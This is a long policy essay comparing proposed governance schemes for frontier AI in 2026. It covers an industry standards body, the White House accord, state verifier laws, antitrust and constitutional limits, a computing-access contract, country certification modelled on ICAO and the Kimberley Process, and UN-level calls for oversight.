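The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Amodei called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

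SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit auditors. It would also spell out how labs should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

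Candidates under discussion for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. The safety researchers Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers. The working group had not yet approached some of the candidates. People of this standing could give SAFA a reputation to protect, but the companies would choose them, whereas FINRA's board must follow SEC-approved rules.

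Membership was unsettled in September. The group did not expect the first assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models, but SAFA would write the benchmarks that decide whose models need assessment, so it could include them later. Some people in the industry feared that this power would let the three leading firms set conditions for entry to their own market. The same companies had founded an earlier industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, with Microsoft. A person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, and suggested that companies and policymakers sometimes create one just to respond to public concern.

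SAFA would call itself a self-regulatory organisation, as FINRA does, but would lack the law that makes FINRA effective. Stan reports that the plan set out no enforcement powers. A lab that disliked a SAFA ruling could presumably leave, losing some reputation but not its right to sell models. A body run by three firms would be a trade association unless outsiders gained real authority in it.

### The White House accord

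President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

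Each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models during training and use, including for any attempt to hack other systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, as would an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board would receive the reports and make sure that the problems were fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a concession that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

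The accord covers training as well as release, which is an advantage over Hassabis's plan. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both report passing an audit even if one audit was much harder. Zuckerberg, who had opposed new regulation, praised the accord, probably because each company keeps control of its own audit.

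The companies have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting with officials on 3 December, the White House said the signatories would form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim to" have their board committees review compliance by the January date. Missing a deadline carries no stated penalty, but the dates at least let outsiders check whether a company has kept its promises.

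### Private verifiers under state law

State legislators have considered a different use of private expertise, in which several licensed verifiers compete under government supervision. Supporters usually call these verifiers independent verification organisations, but a 2025 California senate bill, SB 813, called them "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". As introduced, the bill would have let the state attorney general license private bodies for three years at a time to examine AI developers and certify those that reduced risks to an acceptable level. A certified developer could then have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injuries caused by its model.

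Developers in such a scheme would seek certification for protection from lawsuits. A developer could release a model without certification, but it would then go to court without that protection. This incentive could work well for a company that expects to be sued, and much less well where the harm is hard to trace to one model. Competing verifiers might find better ways of testing, but like forestry auditors, they would have a reason to please the clients who pay them. The main safeguard is the attorney general's power to withdraw a verifier's licence, which depends on the state noticing that the verifier has become lax.

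Lawmakers have gone further with audits than with this kind of protection. According to the lawyer Jonathan Tam, an Illinois law introduces annual independent compliance audits from 2028. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Connecticut has a narrower law on internal reporting and whistleblowers. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits and evaluations before deployment, and some would create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. None had become law by late November 2026.

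### What each design could compel

FINRA can enforce its rules because brokers must belong to it, its examiners can get the information they need, and it can put a firm out of business. The plans for an AI standards body include few of these features.

| Design | Must firms join? | Independent seats | Access to models | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA (for brokers) | Yes, by federal law | Public governors outnumber industry's | Examiners can demand any relevant records | Can fine or expel a firm, with SEC review |
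| Hassabis's body | Not at first; later a condition of US deployment | Technical experts and open-source representatives, number unstated | Up to 30 days before release, at first by choice | Yes, once review becomes compulsory |
| Treasury plan | Undecided in July | Undecided in July | Undecided in July | Undecided in July |
| SAFA | No legal duty | Outside figures considered for top posts | Own testing still under discussion | None set out |
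| White House accord | No | One board committee inside each company | Auditor that each company hires | None |
| Verifiers under SB 813, as introduced | No | Each verifier separate from the developer | Terms of the certificate | None; can withhold a certificate |

Only Hassabis's later stage would let anyone outside a company stop a release, and it would need a law to work as he described. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot by itself make private companies join a body and obey it. In FINRA's case, Congress took 45 years to make membership compulsory, so the voluntary stage could last a long time. AI companies might accept compulsion sooner after a serious accident, or if the federal government kept intervening unpredictably. They might also lose interest in a law once the voluntary body had calmed the public.

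A standards body's access to models may matter as much as its power to stop releases. The Council on Foreign Relations article says that outside evaluators now see models at the company's discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. A body with strong legal powers would still struggle if the lab chose what it saw. Better access would also create a danger that FINRA never faced, because a body that held early versions of every leading model, with reports on what they could do, would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies.

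### Competitors agreeing on rules

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and competitors in a standards body make agreements with each other. Courts usually tolerate industry standards because they often help customers, but they scrutinize standards that exclude a rival. In 1980 makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited about 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipe in its model electrical code. The proposal to allow plastic pipe failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel makers were not immune from antitrust liability just because governments often adopted the code.

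SAFA could face a similar lawsuit if a developer of open models failed an assessment written by its largest competitors. The risk would be greater if the labs agreed to slow down together, because an agreement among competitors to produce less is close to what antitrust law was made to prevent. Safety would be a sympathetic motive, but courts have generally not let competitors limit competition on the grounds that it is dangerous.

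Government supervision offers some protection from antitrust liability. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that brokers who charged fixed commissions, which would ordinarily be plain price-fixing, were immune because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise those commissions. By dropping federal oversight from their plan, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave up the best legal protection for the most useful rule they could adopt. They could reduce the antitrust risk by publishing their tests, giving rivals a hearing and a vote, and asking the Justice Department whether it would object to a specific agreement. These precautions would probably be enough for rules on reporting and auditors' qualifications, but a joint slowdown would be safer if Congress passed a law authorizing it.

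### How much power a private body may hold

The Constitution limits the protection that government can give. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) reproduces an argument by Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas. He accepts that there is a serious case for delegating authority to private experts, since the government knows less than the labs and regulates too slowly. But he adds that audited self-regulation has failed repeatedly and faces constitutional barriers that its advocates may not fully acknowledge.

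One barrier is a doctrine against giving government power to private parties. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, with the miners' agreement, set working hours and wages that bound their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised scheme in which producers proposed prices and a government commission set them. A system that let three leading labs write binding safety rules for every other developer would be close to the law the Court struck down.

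Recent cases show that private regulators need real government supervision. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against the private horse-racing authority because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the authority's rules, and Congress amended the law within weeks. Courts later disagreed about whether the authority's enforcement power was lawful. In November 2024 an appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine Securities, a Utah broker, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

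The Alpine ruling affects whether a private AI body could stop a release. Such a body might need to block a dangerous model within days, but a block that took effect before any official had reviewed it would be the easiest to challenge. Letting the private body test the model and a federal agency decide whether to block it would probably solve the legal problem. It would also be partial state custody, though milder than the export order against Anthropic.

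### Who pays and who is missing

The Council on Foreign Relations article compares AI labs that fund their own evaluators with the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to grade their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Many bonds with top ratings lost much of their value, and the agencies lost the public's trust. The article recommends that money from outside the industry pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, and that the labs pay for shared testing equipment. This would reduce the companies' influence over the standard without asking taxpayers to cover the large computing bills. It would not help unless the labs also had to give evaluators access to their models.

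Their article also warns that there is no settled method for measuring a frontier model's dangers. Benchmarks soon become too easy, and a certificate may no longer describe a model after its developer changes it. Hassabis's plan to revise the tests every quarter addresses part of this problem, but leaves open what happens to a model that passed an old test and would fail the new one.

None of the American designs gives campaign groups, trade unions or consumers a seat. Hassabis would give places to technical experts and open-source developers, and the people considered for SAFA are mostly former officials, investors and researchers. The accord's outsiders are auditors whom the companies hire. The forestry label gives outside groups more power, since its environmental and social chambers can each block a change. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the public will not trust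 a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and leaves out jobs, privacy and inequality.

Supporters can reasonably reply that a body testing for bioweapons skills needs biologists and engineers more than an assembly that balances different interests, and that a wide agenda could slow it down. Hassabis writes that the wider questions belong to the whole of society and cannot be left to technologists. But even a narrow test needs a threshold for acceptable risk, and his plan gives the public no part in setting it. A few public seats with votes on the thresholds would address this without turning every technical test into a negotiation. FINRA, a mainstream institution, already has a majority of public governors.

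### Developers outside the United States

Hassabis wrote that his framework could apply to frontier models from any country. In its compulsory form, it would bind a Chinese or French developer deploying a model in the American market, much as the AI Act binds American firms in Europe. Financial regulation works in roughly the same way. A foreign broker that seeks American customers usually has to register with the SEC and join FINRA, but FINRA has no authority over what the firm sells in Frankfurt.

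The voluntary designs reach only those who agree to them. The accord's six signatories are all American, and a foreign lab would gain little by joining SAFA unless customers or governments asked for its approval. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* doubted that China would heed an American standards body. In the same week as Hassabis's proposal, the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Claims Journal describes as a rival to more expensive American systems. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called it "concerning" and blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly through efforts to make AI models subject to government approval. If rules bound only American labs, that argument would grow stronger each time a foreign competitor caught up.

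Friendly governments might adopt the American tests as their own, but the proposals differ on how likely this is. Frazier thinks that other nations may accept an independent evaluator more readily than one run solely by the US government. The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan will be reluctant to accept a body funded by American industry. ICANN's history partly supports both views, since other governments tolerated a private Californian corporation but resented the US government's authority over it.

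Other governments have made their own plans. On 22 September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, according to Stan. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to form a coalition of countries willing to regulate AI. On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic launched a set of principles at Buckingham Palace under the king's patronage. Under the principles, developers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but the sponsors did not design the principles to shape a future regulatory system.

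## Applying the certificate and the contract to frontier AI

The voluntary American plans would reach only the developers that agree to them. ICANN and the Kimberley Process reach further because they control access. Registries sign ICANN's contracts to get a place in the internet's root zone, and countries adopt the Kimberley rules because members refuse uncertified diamonds. A contract for frontier AI could bind developers that need advanced chips or cloud computing, and a certificate could bind countries that want to sell AI abroad.

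### A contract for computing power

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. A handful of companies design the chips, and a handful of cloud companies rent them out on that scale. Computing power is therefore the most likely substitute for the root zone that Mueller thinks AI lacks.

Nobody has set up an ICANN for computing, but one could work through contracts. A non-profit body would sign agreements with chipmakers and the large cloud companies, which would promise to supply large clusters of chips only to accredited developers. To become accredited, a developer would promise by contract to test its models, protect their weights, report serious accidents and follow any later rules that the body's members adopted by an agreed procedure. Civil society groups could vote on those rules, as non-commercial users do at ICANN. A developer that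 broke its promises would lose its accreditation, subject to arbitration, and then its access to large clusters.

Cloud companies could do much of the daily work. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites proposals that they keep records, verify what developers tell them, cut off offenders and check who their customers are, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Ansari rated 20 ways of supervising models once they are in use and found that commercial technology already exists for 15. But that finding holds only if the company running the model cooperates and its users are not very skilled. None of the 20 was adequate against a powerful state running a model itself.

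ICANN oversees the root file, which a registry cannot take with it if it leaves. An AI body would own no chips and would depend on suppliers that lose a sale whenever they refuse a customer. A chipmaker could leave the body and keep selling chips. Suppliers that agreed among themselves to refuse customers would also face antitrust risk, as do the labs behind the American standards body. The US government gave ICANN its job and helped get the largest registry to sign, so ICANN did not have to win over the root's owner. An AI body would probably need the same help from a government.

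### Certifying countries instead of firms

Trager, Harack and colleagues made the fullest proposal for a certificate in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Most of them were university researchers, and two worked at Microsoft. They want governments to found an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would set minimum standards for regulating frontier AI. Its auditors would check whether each country had written the standards into law and could enforce them. The IAIO would certify the countries that passed and leave them to supervise their own firms.

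This design, in which an international body collects the facts and national governments impose the penalties, comes from aviation, shipping and banking. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits national aviation regulators, not airlines. It cannot ground a plane, but American officials can bar a country's airlines from the United States if its regulator falls short of ICAO's standards. Ships from countries that fail to meet the International Maritime Organization's standards can be detained in foreign ports. The Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering.

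The proposal excludes military AI. Trager and his co-authors expected arms control to be slow and thought the serious risks would appear first in the private sector, which builds most frontier models.

They sketch one possible set of standards, under which every certified country would license models, developers and data centres. A model would need a licence if its training used more than about 10^24 computing operations. Before training, the developer would tell the regulator what data and hardware it planned to use, and the regulator would be able to check that the training ran on that hardware. The developer would also need a licence, which it would get by showing good security and a clean record. Any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need one too, and its operator would have to account for the chips it bought, refuse unlicensed customers and report anyone training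 a frontier model. Cloud companies would thus have much the same job as under the contract, but the law would require them to do it.

A data centre with 900 chips would need no licence, but it could train a model that did need one in under six weeks. A leading chip of 2023 could do at most about 10^15 operations a second, and 900 of them running at a more realistic third of that speed would reach 10^24 operations in about 39 days. A developer who did this without a licence would be breaking the law, but the data centre would have no duty to report it. Trager and colleagues offered the numbers only as examples, and suggested that regulators might do better to measure a data centre's total speed than to count its chips.

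Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. Each country could decide on these bans for itself, or the IAIO could make them a condition of certification. Trager and colleagues see a large advantage in making them a condition. Punishing a rule-breaker normally hurts the country that does it and benefits everyone, so each government waits for another to act. If a government must write the bans into law to keep its own certificate, enforcement becomes the default, and governments would have to coordinate to avoid it.

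The same feature could make the scheme collapse. Suppose a country's AI companies earn $10 billion a year abroad and complying with the standards would cost $4 billion. If certified countries make up 60% of the foreign market, staying outside costs $6 billion, so the country joins. If a member with 35% of the market then leaves, being outside costs only $2.5 billion, less than complying, so the country has a reason to leave too. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could lead others to leave in this way. Joining can spread in the same way, which is why Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, would begin with a few major countries and let the trade bans draw in the rest.

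The Kimberley Process already makes a trade ban a condition of membership, yet its members stopped only a handful of shipments from embargoed countries. The IAIO would therefore have to check how well countries enforce their bans. This is closer to the approach of the Financial Action Task Force, which grades countries on results as well as laws.

As evidence that their models work, Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, with many thousand times more passengers. But aircraft and pilot training improved greatly over the same period, and ICAO began its compulsory audits of countries only in 1999. Trager and colleagues also report that 76% of countries complied with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. This is better evidence that pressure on countries changes their laws,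 but it does not show that criminals launder less money, which the report acknowledges is hard to measure.

### Who would run the certifying body

Trager and colleagues left open whether the IAIO would be a UN agency, an independent non-profit like ICANN, or a public-private partnership like Gavi, the vaccine alliance, whose board includes governments, companies and charities. They thought a private or mixed body might be faster and a purely governmental one more legitimate. The board would have members from countries with and without frontier developers, and from technical and civil society groups. They suggested borrowing the IAEA's rule reserving board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

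Firms would help develop the standards, but the proposed board reserves no seats for them. Only the public-private version would clearly give them a say in decisions. In the other versions, the IAIO might still qualify as a multi-stakeholder regime because civil society would sit on the board alongside governments.

Countries without the money to build a regulator could ask the IAIO to inspect their firms, and would keep the power to punish them. Countries with leading labs would do their own inspections. This is meant to protect trade secrets, since an international inspector who learned how to train a model more cheaply could take the method to a rival. As a result, the countries whose developers matter most would have the least outside inspection.

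### One model under both designs

Suppose a developer in country A is planning a new model and wants hospitals and banks in country B to use it. Country C has strong developers of its own and stays outside the regime.

Under the contract model, the developer signs an accreditation agreement with the body and then a supply agreement with a cloud company, both before training. Neither government signs anything. The cloud company checks the accreditation and refuses to rent out chips without it.

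After training, an outside evaluator accredited by the body tests the model for dangerous skills, such as help with making biological weapons. If the model fails, the body can tell the cloud company not to run it for customers, and the developer can take the dispute to arbitration. If it passes, the developer can offer it in country B the same day. A hospital there accepts the safety terms as part of its subscription, much as the bakery in Osaka accepts ICANN's trademark procedure. Country B can still ban the model under its own law, but it has no vote in the body unless the founders give it one. Patients harmed by the model have no contract with the evaluator or the cloud company, so they would have to sue in an ordinary court.

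Under the certificate, the work starts earlier, because country A must first pass a licensing law and satisfy the IAIO's auditors. Both governments have accepted the standards. The developer deals only with its own regulator, files its training plan there and receives a licence. The developer or an outside evaluator, not the IAIO, then tests the finished model, and A's regulator decides whether to allow its release.

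Country B's officials check that A is on the certified list and let the model in, although B may add stricter rules. If A's regulator became careless, the IAIO could withdraw the certificate. That would shut out every developer in A, including the careful ones, so the IAIO would hesitate to do it to an important country, as Kimberley Process members did with Zimbabwe. A public warning list, like the Financial Action Task Force's, would be a more credible first penalty.

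If country C stays outside, the outcome under the contract depends on where C gets its chips. If its developers have to buy or rent them from the body's suppliers, they must sign or stop training large models, and C's government will have a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Once it has one, C's developers can skip the tests and sell to hospitals in B at a lower price, because the contract doesn't require B to refuse them.

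Under the certificate, B must keep out C's model, and both A and B must stop selling advanced chips to C. This puts more pressure on C, but it also hurts B, whose hospitals lose what may be the cheapest model. C could retaliate against B's other exports. If C is as large as the United States or China, B might give up its certificate to keep the trade.

The import ban would also be hard to apply. A refrigerator maker in a third country might have used C's model to write its software, and customs officers could not tell. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Banning only the sale of C's models and online services would be easier but would weaken the incentive. Any ban would also have to comply with world trade law. The diamond scheme obtained a WTO waiver, but WTO members normally decide by consensus, so C could probably block one for AI. The bans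 would then have to rely on the existing exceptions for national security and public safety, and C could challenge that.

Neither design protects A and B from harm that begins in C. A criminal in C could use C's model to attack a bank in B without exporting anything.

### Where the comparisons fail

Unlike diamonds or places in the DNS root, models can be copied, so nobody can recall one whose weights are on thousands of private computers. Mark Datysgeld made this argument in the comments on CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*. He pointed out that people can already do a wide range of legal and illegal work with open models on a consumer graphics card, and can retrain those models to get around a policy they dislike.

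The best reply is that rules can apply before anyone copies a model. Under the certificate, a regulator would see the training plan, require protection against theft and decide whether the developer could publish the weights. Training the newest models also still requires data centres. If a dangerous skill reached home computers a year later, software companies would have an extra year to repair the weaknesses it could exploit. This is a good argument for controlling the next frontier model, but such controls would not affect models that are already public. The delay may also shrink. Ansari describes capable models becoming small enough for ordinary hardware, and cites one researcher who thinks efficient open models have already made control over computing partly obsolete.

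Officials can weigh and value a diamond, but tests may miss some of what an AI model can do. Some abilities appear only when someone connects the model to other software or gives it more time to work on each answer. Ansari gives an example where a skill that would normally take 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24 if the model does much more computing when people use it. That model would be well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and right at the threshold suggested for the IAIO.

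Common rules can even make missed dangers more likely. Suppose a test misses one dangerous model in ten. If A and B each used a test of that quality and the two failed independently, only one dangerous model in a hundred would get past both. If B saves money by accepting A's result or using the same test, one in ten gets through.

Defenders of certification can answer that a certificate need not rest on a single test. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, identify two common ways certification fails. Firms display the symbol without changing their practice, or the scheme changes practice without reaching its goal. They recommend that AI certificates emphasise things of lasting value, such as ethics training for developers, and adjust the technical criteria as the technology changes. Certificates could also cover incident reports, security and the power to withdraw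 a model. Countries can share a minimum standard and keep their own checks, as they do in aviation. After a Russian charter flight from Sharm el Sheikh crashed in 2015, Britain stopped all flights to and from the airport without waiting for ICAO.

Export law creates a different problem, mainly for the contract. A private body could promise chips to every developer that signs, but chipmakers have to obey their governments. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, notes that in January 2025 the Biden administration, which already controlled chip exports, added controls on the weights of some advanced models. The next administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, but kept and adapted the chip controls. A developer in a country that Washington distrusts could therefore obey every safety term and still get no chips. Washington could also, if it wanted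 the sale, let a developer that breaks the terms keep its supply.

Governments could fix this by writing the safety terms into export licences, so that the law and the contract were consistent. The body would then have the state backstop it lacks. But one or two governments would control the body's chokepoint, and other countries would resent this as they resented the US Commerce Department's control of the root. The country certificate works better with export law, because governments control exports and would be making the promise.

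Safety rules also don't naturally appeal to users the way a single root does. A hospital that buys an untested model may be happy with it, because the harm falls on strangers if someone else uses the same model to design a weapon. Buyers therefore have little reason to enforce the rules, and developers outside the scheme can attract them with lower prices.

But developers would benefit from a common standard if it spared them a different test in every country. Trager and colleagues mention the International Electrotechnical Commission, the standards body for electrical goods, which bars countries in its system from repeating tests already done elsewhere. A developer that could test once and sell in 50 countries would have a business reason to join, and might lobby its own government to stay certified. This incentive is the most convincing answer to the problem of demand, but it conflicts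 with the need for independent second tests. A reasonable compromise would be to accept foreign results on ordinary matters, such as documentation and bias, and let countries repeat the few tests for catastrophic dangers.

### Mok, Bekele and who holds the chokepoints

In early 2026, Chris McElroy, a marketer who had sat on ICANN working groups, posted 21 questions on CircleID about the relevance of internet governance to AI. One was whether the lack of a root makes AI easier or harder to govern. Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford and a trustee of the Internet Society, replied on the same site in *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*.

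Mok thought the internet had been unusually lucky. The US government wanted to hand over control, and engineers had already built working institutions. Domain names also had to be unique, so somebody could charge for them, and the fees funded ICANN and outsiders' participation in it. AI has none of these advantages. People once wanted one internet for the whole world, but Mok doubted that any sane person wants "one world, one AI". Most governments like the idea of having their own AI.

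He did want AI governance to copy the internet's bottom-up decision-making and sharing of power. In his view, American policy helps companies capture government, Chinese policy lets government capture companies, and neither leaves anything for civil society. He dismissed the international AI summits as "roadshows" where the hosts seek investment.

Sophia Bekele replied on 6 March with the list of ICANN review cases described earlier, and accused Mok of holding ICANN up as a template. She wanted a new institution that could consider evidence of staff misconduct as well as board decisions, and that would let poorer countries help write the rules. She cited the declaration from India's AI summit that February, which had 88 signatories, as a sign that these countries wanted a say. CircleID also published Mok's answer the next day. He wrote that ICANN "cannot be a model for AI governance" and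 that he had been arguing against the idea. He thought AI governance should include more kinds of people, and that a declaration by governments did not achieve this.

Bekele responded by quoting a July 2024 post in which, she said, Mok had called ICANN a "potential model". The passage matches Sam Altman's *Washington Post* article of that month, so Mok was probably quoting Altman. Neither Mok nor Bekele would copy ICANN, so they disagree less than it seemed. Mok thinks civil society benefited from being in ICANN from the start, even if its role was partly decorative, and Bekele thinks a seat is worth little without a remedy. Her objection also applies to the computing contract, because the people most exposed to harm would not have signed it.

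Alejandro Pisanty, a Mexican academic and former ICANN director, was doubtful for another reason. In the mailing-list thread *FW* (Crépin-Leblond, 2026), he agreed that AI so far has no central point of control like the naming system's. He also compared AI with tobacco and pollution, where powerful companies denied the problem, then denied responsibility, and accepted rules only once they feared worse ones. Even then, they pushed for the weakest rules and tried to capture the regulator. On this view, firms would sign a contract or support a certificate mainly when legislation looked likely, which fits the timing of the American labs' plans.

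Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore who co-wrote the proposal for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, argues that AI has four chokepoints, contrary to the claim that it has none: computing power, cloud services, model development and deployment. He worries that a few firms in a few countries hold them, "controlled by a handful of men". An AI body would have to persuade those firms to use the chokepoints against their own interests, or have governments compel them.

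He cites the chip controls as evidence that states have power, but argues that states and companies hold different kinds of power and may have no reason to use them for a common purpose. That possibility counts against both designs, because the contract needs companies to restrain their customers and themselves, and the certificate needs governments to give up trade. Neither design could work with only one of the two groups, since companies know what the models can do and governments can close a market.

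### What governments proposed in late 2026

Some governments acted without waiting for firms to design a scheme. On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counts 22 leaders who endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore and the president of the European Commission. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and Mistral are based, did not endorse it.

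The leaders asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, support verification and call governments together when an AI system crossed a defined level of capability. The call is not binding, and its sponsors did not define the levels. It treats firms as the parties to be controlled. It asks them to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" and to give evaluators enough access, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). A company cannot make a test legally mandatory for itself, so this request depends on national laws that most signatories have not passed.

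The institution would also depend on firms more than its sponsors acknowledged. Governments can meet when a model crosses a threshold only if somebody tells them it has, and the developer usually finds out first. The licences in Trager and colleagues' proposal would solve this by showing regulators the training plan in advance. In their call, the leaders ask for shared reporting of serious incidents, but those reports would usually reach governments after the threshold had been crossed.

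The call's sponsors wanted to build on what the UN already has. The General Assembly had created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue, which the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms* describes as a platform for states and stakeholders to discuss the issues. Firms can therefore speak in the Dialogue, but no participant, including governments, makes rules there. According to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres invited experts from frontier labs to engage with the panel, giving firms a role as sources of evidence.

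Guterres went further on 23 November at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. He asked UN members to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing system and minimum requirements for independent control, according to the Romanian news report *Secretarul ONU* (Știrile ProTV). His speech also covered comparable assessments, lessons from serious incidents and help for countries to test AI in local conditions, without assuming that one model suits everyone (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)).

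The request at the end of the summit was weaker. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, the call from Bridgetown asked governments to "begin discussions" on a framework, which they could do without ever agreeing on one. Guterres also warned that power was moving from states to a small number of companies and people. He proposed that independent overseers watch the companies, but did not propose giving companies a share in the decisions.

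France's approach gives firms a larger role. In a video message to the summit, President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and he argued that market access should depend on accepting its principles. Company leaders sign alongside governments, and losing market access would be the penalty, as it is under the country certificate. But signing the principles does not give anyone a vote on the rules that follow. Macron's condition would also need laws in each market and principles precise enough for an official to decide whether a company had broken them.

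The one-year deadline is conceivable. Trager and colleagues thought governments could settle the structure of a new organisation within six months of a summit, leaving the technical standards for later. They point out that in 1944, 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the convention that created ICAO. But those governments were mostly wartime allies, and the great powers shared an interest in safe flights that they do not yet share in AI. Chesterman observes that major international institutions have usually followed a catastrophe, and that when UN members discussed AI at their 2024 summit, there was little support for an ambitious body and even less money for one. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade the American and Chinese governments to take part.
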